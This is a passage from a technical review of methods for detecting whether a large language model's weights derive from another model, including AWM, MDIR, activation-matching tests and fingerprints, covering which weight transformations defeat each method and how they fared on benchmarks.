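We can see why by expanding the square. Only the term $-2\,\mathrm{tr}(Q^{\top}A^{\top}B)$ depends on $Q$, where $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. This trace equals $\sum_j \sigma_j z_j$, where the $\sigma_j$ are the singular values and the $z_j$ are the diagonal entries of the orthogonal matrix $M^{\top}Q^{\top}L$. No entry of an orthogonal matrix exceeds 1, so the sum is largest when that matrix is the identity, which means $Q = LM^{\top}$.

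For example, let $A$ have rows $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. The 53-degree rotation from the introduction turns them into $(1.2, 1.6)$ and $(-0.8, 0.6)$, and Procrustes recovers the rotation exactly. If further training then changes the rows to $(1.3, 1.5)$ and $(-0.7, 0.6)$, Procrustes returns a rotation by about 49 degrees. The solution is unique only if $A^{\top}B$ has full rank, so $A$ and $B$ need at least as many rows as columns.

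### When the fit creates the similarity

Zhu and colleagues tried to undo rotations by least squares but abandoned the method because it also produced a rotation that aligned independent models. They had the same problem when they fitted activations instead of weights.

Random numbers are enough to produce this effect. Fill two matrices of width 4,096 with unrelated, normally distributed numbers, and their cosine similarity is close to zero. The best alignment raises it to roughly these values, which follow from the theory of random matrices:

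| Rows in each matrix | After the best reordering and sign flips | After the best rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| 4,096 | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| 32,000 | 0.02 | 0.30 |

A rotation has enough free parameters to turn 100 vectors almost exactly onto 100 others, so it can make unrelated models look similar. Reordering is much less flexible, but it can also create spurious similarity. In both cases, fitting the transformation on some of the weights and comparing the models on others removes the spurious similarity.

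Holding out weights does not help if independently trained models resemble each other. Tran and colleagues review work in which researchers aligned networks from different training runs and could then often connect them by a straight line in weight space along which the error stayed low. This suggests that the networks had learned some of the same features in a different order. Alignment would then find real similarity even without copying, and only control pairs, trained the same way from different seeds, can show how much similarity to expect.

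### Canonical forms

An investigator can put each model separately into a standard arrangement, called a *canonical form*, instead of fitting the models to each other. For example, they can sort the neurons of a feed-forward block by the length of their gate columns. In a Llama-type model with folded gains, neither the up-down scaling nor a rotation of the stream changes these lengths. If no two lengths are equal, sorting makes blocks that differ only in the order of their neurons identical.

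Sorting neurons by length is unreliable when lengths are almost equal. Suppose two gate columns have lengths 1.000 and 1.001, and fine-tuning shortens the second by 0.002. The two neurons swap places, and the comparison pairs each with the wrong neuron. In a full-size layer, nearly every neuron has others close to it in length. If 14,336 lengths were spread evenly between 1 and 2, a change of 0.001 would move a neuron past about 14 others.

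Assignment is much more stable because it compares whole columns, not just their lengths. A column with 4,096 entries typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.06 with the closest of 14,336 unrelated columns. A fine-tuned column normally has a much higher similarity to its original.

Canonical forms for rotations have the same weakness. One such form rotates each model's stream so that $E^{\top}E$ is diagonal, with its entries in decreasing order. If two of those entries are 1.01 and 1, changing the off-diagonal entry between them from 0 to 0.01 turns the corresponding axes by 32 degrees.

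### AWM

AWM, a later method from Zeng and colleagues, aligns two models through their embeddings and then compares other weights:

1. Keep only the embedding rows of tokens that both vocabularies contain.
2. Compute the absolute cosine between every embedding column of one model and every column of the other. Each column holds one stream coordinate for all shared tokens.
3. Find the best pairing of columns by assignment, and read each pair's sign from its cosine.
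4. Apply this order and these signs to the rows of the query and key matrices in every layer.
5. Compare each matrix with its counterpart using a similarity that ignores rotations on the head side. Average the absolute values over queries, keys and layers.

If two tokens have embeddings $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 2)$, the signed permutation $S$ from the introduction changes them to $(0, -1)$ and $(2, -1)$. The original embedding matrix has columns $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 2)$, and the new one has columns $(0, 2)$ and $(-1, -1)$. The first original column has absolute cosines of 0.71 and 1 with the new columns, and the second has 1 and 0.71. Assignment therefore pairs the first original column with the second new one, with cosine $-1$, and the second original column with the first new one, with cosine $+1$. Undoing this swap and sign flip restores the original embeddings.

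The similarity in step 5 is *centred kernel alignment*, or CKA. For a query matrix $W_Q$, let $K = W_Q W_Q^{\top}$, which contains the inner product of every two rows. With $\mathbf{1}$ the column vector of ones and $H = I - \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}/d$, the matrix that subtracts the mean,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(K, K') = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(K H K' H)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(K H K H)\;\mathrm{tr}(K' H K' H)}}.$$

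This is the cosine similarity of the two tables of inner products after centring. If a copier multiplies $W_Q$ on the head side by an orthogonal matrix $U$, the table $K$ stays the same because $W_Q U U^{\top} W_Q^{\top} = W_Q W_Q^{\top} = K$, so the investigator does not need to estimate $U$. Renumbering heads and rotating rotary pairs are changes of this type.

To avoid spurious similarity, AWM fits only an order and signs, and it fits them on the embeddings but compares the queries and keys. Standard CKA is also biased because the diagonal entries of $K$ are never negative, so two unrelated square matrices of random numbers score about 0.5. AWM uses a corrected version that sets the diagonal to zero and adjusts for the remaining means, so unrelated matrices have an expected score of about zero. Zeng and colleagues measured how far the scores of related pairs were from the average unrelated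 score, in standard deviations of the unrelated scores. For fine-tuned models, the distance was 18 with standard CKA and 356 with the corrected version. None of their 90 unrelated pairs scored above 0.015.

AWM's matching still worked with only 100 shared tokens. By the estimate for random numbers above, chance matches would then reach cosines of about 0.35, well below the values near 1 that true partners should have.

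### What AWM leaves out

Zeng and colleagues list rotation among the ways of disguising a model that a method should withstand, but in their analysis, general rotations act only on the head side. After a rotation $Q$ of the stream, each new embedding column is a mixture of all the old ones, so no correct pairing of old and new columns exists. For example, if two perpendicular columns of equal length turn by 45 degrees, the absolute cosine between each old column and each new one is 0.71. Both possible pairings then score the same, and neither undoes the rotation. At width 4,096, the assignment would return an essentially arbitrary order, and the comparison of queries and keys would also fail.

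A copier can also defeat the method without a rotation, by flipping the signs of half the gains and of the matching rows of the reading matrices. This changes neither the output nor the embeddings, so the flips can't be detected from the embeddings. It does reverse the sign of about half the off-diagonal entries of $K$, so the score should fall to about zero. Folding the gains into the query and key matrices before step 4 removes this weakness.

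CKA is sensitive to unequal scaling on the head side. A copier can multiply the query columns of one rotary pair by a huge number and divide its key columns by the same number, then do the reverse with a second pair. A single pair then dominates each $K$. If the columns were originally unrelated and equally long, the score falls to about $\sqrt{2/4096} \approx 0.02$ in a model like Llama-2-7B. Rescaling every pair's columns to the same total norm before the comparison undoes this change.

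To handle rotations, the investigator can replace the assignment in step 3 with Procrustes. If $E' = EQ$ and the embeddings have full rank, Procrustes recovers $Q$ exactly. The investigator can then compare $Q^{\top}D_a W_Q$ with the suspect model's folded query matrix, using the same corrected CKA. At width 4,096, this needs at least 4,096 shared tokens, whereas AWM needs only 100. It also needs a new baseline, even though the investigator would still fit on the embeddings and compare other weights. If two independent models arrange words in similar ways, a rotation can align that shared structure, and their queries and keys might then score above zero.

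### Testing the fitted rotation

In *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, Zhang and Goldstein (2026) fit a rotation to the embeddings. Their method, MDIR, tests whether this rotation resembles a mere reordering. Measuring how well the rotation aligns the embeddings would run into the problem of spurious similarity.

MDIR first computes the Procrustes rotation $\hat Q$ between the two embedding matrices on their shared tokens. It then solves an assignment problem to find the permutation $P$ closest to $\hat Q$, which maximizes $c = \mathrm{tr}(P^{\top}\hat Q)$. Here $c$ is the sum of the entries of $\hat Q$ at the positions where $P$ has a 1. If $\hat Q$ is a permutation matrix, $c$ equals the width $d$.

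For a fixed $P$ and a rotation drawn uniformly at random, $c$ is close to a standard normal variable, and the chance of a large value falls off roughly as $e^{-c^2/2}$. MDIR chooses the best of $d!$ permutations, so it multiplies by that number:

$$p = d!\; e^{-c^2/2}.$$

At width 4,096, $p$ drops below 1 once $c$ exceeds about 245. An undisguised copy would have $c$ of nearly 4,096, so even after very heavy retraining, its $c$ can be far above what chance would produce.

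The statistic $c$ can stay high even when a model is badly damaged. Zhang and Goldstein added noise three times as large as the embeddings to those of Qwen3-0.6B. The cosine between the noisy and original embeddings fell to 0.32, and the model did no better than guessing on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but $c$ was still 1,006 out of a possible 1,024.

They also discarded Qwen2.5-0.5B's embeddings and trained new ones from scratch for a different tokenizer. They kept the original model's other weights and continued training them.

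| Training tokens | $c$, out of 896 | Coordinates matched correctly | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 billion | 94.5 | 110 | Not significant |
| 3.28 billion | 179.6 | 828 | $10^{-4750}$ |
| 4.82 billion | 254.6 | 896 | $10^{-11813}$ |
| 12.05 billion | 325.9 | 896 | $10^{-20806}$ |

The rest of the network still used the old basis, and training apparently moved the new embeddings into it. Replacing the embeddings is therefore a poor way to hide a model's origin if its other weights keep their original basis.

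As a control, Zhang and Goldstein trained four models with 291 million weights, one for each combination of two random seeds and two datasets. MDIR linked the models that shared a seed but found no significant relation between models with different seeds, even when they were trained on the same data. The exact p-values are less trustworthy, because the proof that $\hat Q$ is uniformly random assumes that the embeddings are normally distributed, as they are before training. Training would preserve this uniformity if the optimizer treated all directions alike, but Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that Adam does not.

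The statistic can fail to detect copying after a general rotation. If $E' = EQ$, then $E^{\top}E' = (E^{\top}E)\,Q$. The first factor is symmetric and positive definite, so Procrustes returns $\hat Q = Q$. This estimate is exact, but if the copier drew $Q$ uniformly at random, $\hat Q$ has the same distribution that MDIR assumes for unrelated models, so the p-value is no more likely to be significant than it would be without copying. Zhang and Goldstein's theorem on disguises covers only reordering combined with a positive scale factor, and they acknowledge in an appendix that a general rotation may hide the relation at this stage.

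A copier can also disguise the model more simply, by negating every matrix that writes to the stream or reads from it. This multiplies the whole stream by $-1$ without changing the gains or the output. The result is $\hat Q = -I$, which has no positive entries, so $c$ is zero. Taking absolute values before the assignment, as AWM does, prevents this. The correction factor then becomes $2^d\,d!$, which raises the threshold at width 4,096 only from about 245 to 256.

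If the embeddings give no significant result, MDIR keeps $\hat Q$ as the estimated rotation, undoes it in the other weights and repeats the test there. For the queries, it fits a second rotation on the head side and checks whether it resembles a permutation. If the copier rotated only the stream, the second rotation should be close to the identity, so this fallback can in principle detect the copy. It fits the first rotation on one set of weights and tests on another, a safeguard that plain least squares lacks. But the deliberate attacks in Zhang and Goldstein's experiments were noise and a new tokenizer, so the experiments don't measure how often the method detects rotated models. Zhang and Goldstein also note that the fallback may not recover a general invertible matrix between values and outputs.

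### Two matchings that should agree

The robust test of Zhu and colleagues matches neurons by their activations, the numbers they produce when the model runs on real text, so it doesn't need to estimate a rotation. For a normalized token $x$, the activations of neuron $j$ are its gate value $x g_j$ and up value $x u_j$. Rotating the stream or replacing the gains changes the weights but not these values.

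The investigator runs both models on the same text and records every neuron's gate values and up values. The investigator then matches the neurons of a layer in one model with those in the other by solving an assignment problem twice, once using the cosine similarity of their gate values and once using that of their up values. The evidence is how closely the two matchings agree.

Anyone who reorders the gate columns of a copied model has to reorder the up columns the same way, so in a copy, matching on either set should pair each column index with the same partner. In unrelated models, assignment will also produce two matchings, however poor, but there is no obvious reason for them to agree, because a chance similarity between two gate columns doesn't make the corresponding up columns similar.

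Zhu and colleagues measure agreement with Spearman's rank correlation. If the two matchings send neuron $i$ to $\pi_1(i)$ and $\pi_2(i)$, and there are $h$ neurons,

$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i \bigl(\pi_1(i) - \pi_2(i)\bigr)^2}{h(h^2 - 1)}.$$

Suppose the gate matching for four neurons is $(3, 1, 4, 2)$. An identical up matching gives $r = 1$, while $(3, 1, 2, 4)$ gives $r = 0.2$. With 11,008 neurons, as in a layer of Llama-2-7B, $r$ has a standard deviation of about 0.01 for random matchings, so even a modest correlation is strong evidence that the matchings are related. The test converts $r$ into a number between 0 and 1 that should behave like a p-value, then combines these numbers across all layers with Fisher's method.

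The test covered 21 models with the architecture of LLaMA-7B, which form 210 pairs.

| Pairs | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 141 | Spread almost evenly between 0 and 1 |
| Related | 69 | All at or below $2.2 \times 10^{-308}$ |

The value $2.2 \times 10^{-308}$ is about the smallest positive number that ordinary 64-bit arithmetic can represent at full precision. Copies of Llama-2-7B and two of its descendants, disguised with rotated streams and new gains, gave results just as extreme.

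No theorem guarantees that the robust test outputs a valid p-value. Zhu and colleagues prove validity for a different test, which matches neurons once and checks whether they are still in their original order, but someone who copies a model can defeat that test by reordering the neurons. The evidence for the robust test is that its results on 141 model pairs are evenly spread. Those pairs come from only six families of models, so they represent at most 15 distinct combinations of independently trained ancestors. This is enough to show that false alarms are not common, but not to confirm probabilities anywhere near $10^{-308}$.

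As written, the test also doesn't account for sign flips, because it matches neurons by ordinary cosines rather than absolute ones. If a copier negates every up column and every down row in a layer, each neuron's up values have a cosine of $-1$ with those of its true partner, so the up matching would be wrong while the gate matching would still be right. Using absolute cosines for the up values would fix this.

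### Retrained and pruned layers

A copier could also replace a layer's neurons by training new ones to do the same job. Zhu and colleagues simulated this with Vicuna-7B, a descendant of Llama-2-7B. For each of its 32 feed-forward blocks in turn, they trained a new block from random weights for 10,000 steps to imitate the original's output on random inputs. Then they compared the new block with the matching block of Llama-2-7B.

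All 32 retrained blocks were still recognizable. The strongest result was $10^{-614}$, in layer 3. The weakest was about $10^{-26}$, in layer 31, where training had largely failed, with a final error of 2.3 compared with at most 0.012 in every other layer. The next weakest was $10^{-174}$. Training a block from scratch thus seems to produce much the same neurons, which is some evidence that a gated block has few other ways to compute its function. Each experiment replaced only one block, so this doesn't show what would happen if a copier retrained them all.

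The same idea extends the test to models without gates. Zhu and colleagues trained gated blocks to imitate the ungated first blocks of GPT-2 and a fine-tuned version of it, then ran the test on the gated blocks. The p-value was $3 \times 10^{-61}$. For GPT-2 and its independently trained predecessor, it was 0.36.

Comparing every layer of one model with every layer of another can also show which layers a developer removed to make a smaller model. Meta said it made Llama-3.2-3B by pruning Llama-3.1-8B. All 28 layers of the smaller model matched layers of the larger one in order, skipping only the larger model's layers 11, 17, 23 and 29. For Llama-3.2-1B, the test identified the source of 13 of the 16 layers. Zhang and Goldstein, who compared weights instead of activations, identified the source of all 16, and the two methods agree on the 13 that both identified.

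Similar training could still make the neurons of independently trained models similar enough for both matchings to agree. To check this, Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the OLMo architecture on the same data, but with different initial weights and a different data order. The robust test gave p-values of 0.81 after 100 million tokens, 0.44 after 1 billion, 0.34 after 10 billion and 0.03 after 18 billion. Four random p-values would include one that low about 10% of the time, so the last result may be chance, but 18 billion tokens is too short a run to rule out a trend. LLaMA-7B and Llama-2-7B, which the same company trained for far longer, had a p-value of 0.049. The usual threshold of 0.05 would have falsely identified both pairs as related. A threshold of $10^{-10}$ would have avoided both errors and still caught all 69 related pairs.

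## Tests on real and deliberately disguised models

Several groups have compared these methods on models of known origin. Zeng and colleagues tested AWM on 150 pairs of models. In 60 of the pairs, one model derives from the other, with ten pairs for each of six kinds of modification: fine-tuning, continued pretraining, conversion to a mixture-of-experts model ("upcycling"), extension to images or sound, reinforcement learning and pruning. The other 90 pairs consist of independent models and include every possible pairing within a group of ten models with about 7 billion weights and within another group of ten with about 13 billion.

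The baselines for AWM included *HuRef*'s invariant terms, raw cosine similarity, Intrinsic Fingerprint and REEF. Intrinsic Fingerprint uses the standard deviations of the attention matrices, while REEF runs both models on the same texts and compares their activations with CKA. In the table, the area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a random derived pair scores higher than a random independent pair, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The other columns give the share of derived pairs each method detects when it wrongly matches at most 1% of independent pairs.

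| Method | AUC | All 60 derived pairs | Continued pretraining | Upcycling | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWM | 1.000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| *HuRef*'s terms | 0.957 | 87% | 50% | 90% | 80% |
| Intrinsic Fingerprint | 0.957 | 75% | 30% | 80% | 40% |
| Raw cosine similarity | 0.860 | 43% | 60% | 0% | 10% |
| REEF | 0.778 | 30% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

Nobody had disguised any of these models, so *HuRef*'s eight misses come from further development, mainly continued pretraining, and aren't evidence that disguising a model would defeat it.

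AWM's result is perfect, but one derived pair scores close to the independent pairs. When the standard deviations that Zeng and colleagues report are converted to scores, Llama-3.2-1B gets only about 0.04 against the larger Llama 3 model that Meta pruned to make it, while the highest independent pair gets 0.015. Llama-3.2-3B scores about 0.30, and every other derived pair scores at least 0.38.

Wang and colleagues tested GhostSpec on 55 pairs of models, 16 of them unrelated. The full method had an F1 score, which combines missed copies and false matches into one number, of 0.987, corresponding to one mistake. The lighter version scored 0.973, corresponding to two. The full method gave Llama-2-7B and OPT-6.7B, which are unrelated, a similarity of 0.50. This is below the cutoff of 0.85 but well above the other unrelated pairs in the main results table, which scored below 0.06. The score falls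 steeply with distance around the cutoff, and the underlying distance for OPT-6.7B is less than twice the distance at the cutoff.

The ranking of methods also depends on the benchmark. On LeafBench, a collection of 65 models from seven base models, *SELF* reports an AUC of 0.987 for *HuRef*'s terms, 0.986 for its own method and 0.878 for REEF. At a 1% rate of false matches, *SELF* detects 98% of the derived models, *HuRef* 89% and REEF 63%.

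The same method's scores can differ greatly with the texts used and between papers. In *SELF*'s experiments, REEF gave Llama-2-7B similarities of 0.19 to 0.24 with seven unrelated models on 200 texts from the question set TruthfulQA, but 0.59 to 0.68 on film reviews. Raw cosine similarity needs no texts, but *SELF* reprints a value of 0.025 for Llama-2-7B and its descendant WizardMath, while a later study measured 0.9996. The gap may come from a change in vocabulary size, which shifts every later entry if the weights are joined into one vector without first being matched up.

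### Reordered copies of two current models

That later study, *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (October 2026), is also the most direct comparison of methods on disguised copies. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, Tang, Wu and colleagues reordered the feed-forward neurons, the units inside attention, the coordinates of the residual stream, or all three together, with three random seeds for each reordering. They compared six methods, including their own, TrFP. For 200 texts, TrFP records how far each layer moves the last token's vector relative to the vector's length, how this changes from one layer to the next, and how far the vector has moved since the embedding.

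Only raw cosine similarity fell substantially:

| Reordered part | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward neurons | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Attention | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Residual stream | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| All three | 0.09 | 0.04 |

*HuRef*'s terms scored 1.0000 in all eight cases, as the algebra requires. TrFP, REEF and two other methods that use activations scored at least 0.996. The small shortfalls from 1 probably come from 16-bit rounding.

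The raw similarities for Llama are close to what you'd expect from the share of weights reordered, but those for Qwen are not. Reordering Qwen2.5-7B's attention matrices brought the cosine down to 0.56, though they hold only about a tenth of the model's weights. The cosine was still 0.47 after reordering the stream, which affects every matrix. This is probably because Qwen2.5 adds bias vectors to its queries, keys and values. If some biases are very large, they dominate the cosine, and reordering the stream doesn't move them.

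Tang and colleagues' formula for attention omits rotary encoding, which both models use. Reordering the query and key coordinates arbitrarily would damage these models, but the activations barely changed, so the researchers presumably moved whole heads or kept the rotary pairs intact. They don't report how much the outputs changed. They also describe AWM, *SELF* and GhostSpec but leave them out of the comparison.

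### Tests of single methods

The disguise tests in *SELF* use OPT-1.3B, an older model without rotary encoding, so any invertible matrix can go between its queries and keys. One test reorders the residual stream, and another inserts random invertible matrices into the heads of the first eight layers. The tests measure the change in output as the largest difference in any vocabulary score on a sequence of ten random tokens, and the changes in weights as sums of absolute differences.

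| Disguise | Output change | Query weight change | Key weight change | Fingerprint distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream reordered | 0.00008 | 2.68 million | 2.40 million | 0.0049 |
| Invertible matrices inserted | 0.00026 | 4.82 million | 2.10 million | 0.0259 |

Inserting the matrices changed the query weights by about 0.14 per entry on average. The fingerprint distances are far below the cutoff of 24, and small compared with the distance of 0.82 that ordinary fine-tuning puts between Llama-2-7B and its chat version. Rounding Llama-2-7B to four bits moves its fingerprint by 0.016, about as much as these disguises move OPT's.

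Wang and colleagues tested GhostSpec on the two disguised copies whose raw similarities were 0.60 and 0.39. Both scored 0.9761, the same as a model compared with itself. The results table labels them as copies of Llama-2-7B, but the list of pairs labels them as copies of its chat version, so it is unclear whether this test combined disguise with fine-tuning.

Zeng and colleagues disguised each of five models in four ways and report 100% for AWM in all 20 cases. The disguises were reordering, sign flips, multiplication by a constant and "orthogonal transformations". The orthogonal transformations were apparently rotations of the queries and keys, since they argue that a general rotation of the stream would not preserve the output. This test was separate from the 150-pair benchmark and included no other method.

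Zhang and colleagues compared measures of a spectrum's shape, such as their power-law exponent, with measures of its scale, such as the largest singular value. They changed the weights in ways that preserve the output and, separately, added noise. The shape measures stayed stable, while the scale measures degraded. Algebra guarantees that the exponent stays stable under the output-preserving changes, so only the noise tests it.

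For most of these experiments, it matters whether the disguise provably leaves the method's numbers unchanged. If it does, the test can reveal a programming error or a rounding problem but provides little evidence about how well the method resists other disguises.

### Fine-tuning to lower the score

Three groups also simulated a copier who knows the method and trains the model to evade it. In *SELF*, the training pushed Llama-2-7B's fingerprint away from the original, but the distance between them stayed below 17 even after the model had become very bad at predicting text. A second experiment pushed the fingerprint towards that of Qwen2.5-7B. Perplexity on one test set reached 4,071, but the fingerprint was still 52.7 from Qwen's and only 6.1 from the original.

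Tang and colleagues trained Falcon3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B for 1,000 steps to lower their TrFP similarity to the originals. Similarity fell almost to $-1$ on the texts the simulated copier had used, but stayed above 0.5, the cutoff for related models, on texts the owner had kept secret. Penalizing similarity more strongly mainly damaged the models. TrFP's resistance to this attack depends on the owner's texts staying secret, which would be difficult if an accuser had to publish the evidence. Wang and colleagues tried a similar attack on GhostSpec with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and concluded that the singular values are hard to change much without harming the model.

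Like the early attempt to train away LLaMA-7B's raw cosine similarity, these experiments do not test function-preserving transformations such as new gains, which change the numbers in both *SELF* and GhostSpec without any training.

### Transformations missing from the tests

The four methods below have no shared disguise test, and none of their tests scales neurons separately.

| Change to the weights | AWM | GhostSpec | *SELF* | TrFP |
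|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons reordered | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stream reordered | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Queries and keys changed | Rotated | Rotated and scaled | Any invertible matrix | Reordered |
| Values and outputs changed | No | Rotated and scaled | No | Reordered |
| Neurons scaled separately | No | No | No | No |
| Stream rotated | No | No | Only with pruning | No |
| Gains folded or replaced | No | No | Only with pruning | No |

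The two exceptions for *SELF* come from a pruning test in its paper. The test used *SliceGPT*, which folds the gains and rotates the stream before deleting coordinates, so the pruned copies of Llama-2-7B had probably undergone both changes. At a pruning ratio of 0.25, which badly damaged the model's predictions, the fingerprint distance was still below 24. This is some evidence that setting the gains to one doesn't prevent *SELF* from recognizing Llama-2-7B. The test doesn't cover extreme new gains chosen by a copier, and the paper gives no distance for rotation and folding without deletion.

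Zhu and colleagues defeated *HuRef*'s terms using copies that had both rotated streams and new gains. Running AWM, GhostSpec and *SELF* on the same copies would be far more informative than another test with reordered weights.

TrFP should pass that test, although Tang and colleagues prove only that reordering doesn't change it. TrFP uses the lengths of vectors in the stream and of the differences between them, and a rotation preserves both. Multiplying the whole stream by a constant has almost no effect, because TrFP rescales its measurements. The transformations inside a block don't change the stream.

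Using activations doesn't guarantee this kind of resistance. *FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) looks for groups of stream coordinates that are active together and compares the groups' activity between models. Reordering the stream only renumbers the members of each group, but a rotation mixes the coordinates, so the method may find different groups.

If a copier fine-tunes a model and then disguises it, the disguise doesn't change an exactly invariant fingerprint, so the copy scores the same as it would have without the disguise. The combination is a harder test for AWM, which has to estimate the disguise from weights that fine-tuning has also changed. The 20 disguised copies that scored 100% don't show how well AWM handles the combination.

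### Thresholds and false accusations

Wang and colleagues tuned each method's threshold on the same 55 pairs used to report its F1 score. This treats the methods equally but makes all of them look better than they would on new models. They then kept GhostSpec's thresholds fixed for 12 new pairs, four of them unrelated, and both versions of GhostSpec classified every pair correctly. The lighter version nearly misclassified one unrelated pair, giving MiniMA-3B a similarity of 0.6097 to Qwen2.5-3B, just under its threshold of 0.61.

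*SELF*'s threshold of 24 is the value that gave the highest accuracy on LeafBench, 99.6%, which the paper reports as its result. The choice to use queries and keys from the first eight layers also came from comparing settings on the paper's own test models. Accuracy stayed above 99% for thresholds from 22 to 26, so the exact value matters little on LeafBench. But a threshold of 23 would have missed a pruned version of Llama-2-7B with 1.3 billion weights, which is at a distance of 23.25.

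Tang and colleagues used 0.5, a threshold from earlier papers, for every method instead of fitting one. They compared 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs of models. TrFP classified every pair correctly, and *HuRef*'s terms identified 94% of the related pairs with no false matches. REEF misclassified every unrelated pair as related. But a common threshold can be unfair. AttnDiff, which compares attention patterns, had average scores of 0.99 for related pairs and 0.75 for unrelated ones, so a higher threshold would probably have prevented many of its false matches.

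AWM's results need no preset threshold. An AUC of 1 means only that some threshold separates the two groups, so an investigator with a new pair still has to choose one. The 1% limit on false matches allows none among the 90 pairs, because one false match would already be 1.1%.

Zeng and colleagues describe AWM's risk of false positives as near zero. They found no false match in 90 pairs, but the pairs are not independent because they come from only 20 models, each appearing in nine pairs. If they were independent, the result would rule out false-positive rates above about 3.3% with 95% confidence. Twenty models can form at most ten pairs that share no model, and ten observations without a false match would rule out only rates above about 26%. The strength of the benchmark's evidence lies somewhere between these two cases. Tang and colleagues' 672 unrelated pairs have the same problem, because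 they come from seven model families and so represent only 21 combinations of families.

Even a false-positive rate of 1% would be too high for searching a public repository. An investigator who compares one suspect model with 1,000 unrelated models would expect about ten false matches.

These counts leave out the size of each score, which is also evidence. No independent pair scored near 0.9 with AWM, so a score that high would be very hard to explain as chance. A score of 0.03 would be much weaker evidence, although it is twice the highest score of any independent pair and close to that of a real descendant, Llama-3.2-1B.

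False-match rates also hold only if the investigator is honest. *SELF* used a search program that repeatedly changed the tokens used for *HuRef*'s terms and kept those that made Llama-2-7B and the unrelated Qwen1.5-7B look most alike. After 100 rounds, the similarity of the feature vectors that *HuRef* derives from its terms rose from 28% to 95%, with no change to either model. *HuRef*'s rule for choosing tokens would prevent this if the accuser had to follow it and someone else could check that they did.

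In real disputes, there is usually no confirmed answer to check the result against. Wang and colleagues used GhostSpec to compare Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE with several other models, and found it most similar to Qwen2.5-14B and a version of Qwen2.5-14B that Nvidia had fine-tuned for mathematics. They call this a potential connection that needs further evidence. Their benchmark can't be used to estimate how often two large models from different companies would score that high by chance, because its 16 unrelated pairs all involve Llama-2-7B or Mistral-7B.

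## What can still be changed without retraining

A low similarity score may mean that the models are unrelated, or that someone changed the weights of a copy in a way the method isn't robust to. To judge the second possibility, an investigator needs to know which changes affect which methods.

The table below covers the exact symmetries of a Llama-type model. "Same" means a method's result doesn't change, apart from rounding. T marks entries where someone has tested at least one change of that kind, and D marks entries that follow from the algebra in earlier sections. The table uses *HuRef*'s products and the singular values of the attention products (as in GhostSpec and *SELF*) as published. The folded products include the gains and use the up-down and gate-gate products for the feed-forward block.

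| Change | Raw cosine | *HuRef*'s products | Folded products | Singular values | AWM | Robust test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons reordered | Changes, T | Same, T | Same, D | Same, T | Same, D | Same, T |
| Neurons scaled by positive factors | Changes, D | Changes, D | Same, D | Same, D | Same, D | Same, D |
| Neurons' signs flipped | Changes, D | Changes, D | Same, D | Same, D | Same, D | Changes, D |
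| Heads renumbered | Changes, T | Same, T | Same, D | Same, D | Same, D | Same, D |
| Query and key pairs rotated | Changes, T | Same, D | Same, D | Same, T | Same, T | Same, D |
| Query and key pairs scaled | Changes, T | Same, D | Same, D | Same, T | Changes, D | Same, D |
| Invertible matrix between value and output | Changes, T | Same, D | Same, D | Same, T | Same, D | Same, D |
| Stream reordered | Changes, T | Same, T | Same, D | Same, T | Same, T | Same, T |
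| Stream multiplied by a positive constant | Changes, D | Same, D | Same, D | Same, D | Same, T | Same, D |
| Gains replaced | Changes, D | Changes, D | Same, D | Changes, D | Changes, D | Same, D |
| Stream rotated and gains replaced | Changes, D | Changes, T | Same, D | Changes, D | Changes, D | Same, T |
| Unembedding columns shifted | Changes, D | Same, D | Same, D | Same, D | Same, D | Same, D |

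No entry is unknown, because algebra can determine the direct effect of any specified change, but the size of several effects is unknown. Nobody has measured how far ordinary-looking new gains move the scores of GhostSpec, *SELF* or AWM. The apparently perfect results in the column for the folded products come entirely from algebra, and how well these products separate real models is also unknown.

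The robust test has the best record against rotation and new gains together. Zhu and colleagues also ran their two tests with proven p-values on the same three disguised copies and got p-values between 0.24 and 0.86, so neither test detected anything. One of the two compares activations, which a rotation doesn't change, so they must have reordered the neurons as well.

Separate scaling of neurons has been tested once, on small networks. Thakur and Khoury compared feed-forward products without embeddings on either side. They disguised copies of networks with 16 residual blocks of width 48, using scale factors between 0.1 and 10. The products still separated all copies from all unrelated networks. A comparison of singular values had an AUC of 0, meaning every disguised copy looked less related to its original than every unrelated network did. This would be expected if the singular values came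 from single matrices, where the scale factors don't cancel.

Thakur and Khoury acknowledge that rotating the residual stream would defeat their score, but they argue that learned gains make such a rotation impossible in Llama and Mistral models. This is mistaken because gain folding removes that obstacle, and AWM's analysis contains the same mistake. Adding embeddings and gains to their products would fix the score.

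### Changes of shape

All the changes in the table keep every matrix the same size. Liu and colleagues use the term "weight repackaging" for a different kind of reuse, in which a developer adds layers to an open model or widens its feed-forward blocks and then trains it further. Several such changes leave the model's function exactly the same until the further training starts.

*Split neurons.* One neuron can become several that do the same job together. Recall that a gated neuron with gate column $g$, up column $u$ and down row $d$ contributes $\mathrm{SiLU}(xg)\,(xu)\,d$. Suppose that several new neurons replace it, all with the gate column $g$, and that their up columns $u^{(i)}$ and down rows $d^{(i)}$ satisfy $\sum_i u^{(i)} d^{(i)} = u\,d$. Their joint contribution is

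$$\sum_i \mathrm{SiLU}(xg)\,(x u^{(i)})\,d^{(i)} = \mathrm{SiLU}(xg)\;x\Bigl(\sum_i u^{(i)} d^{(i)}\Bigr) = \mathrm{SiLU}(xg)\,(xu)\,d,$$

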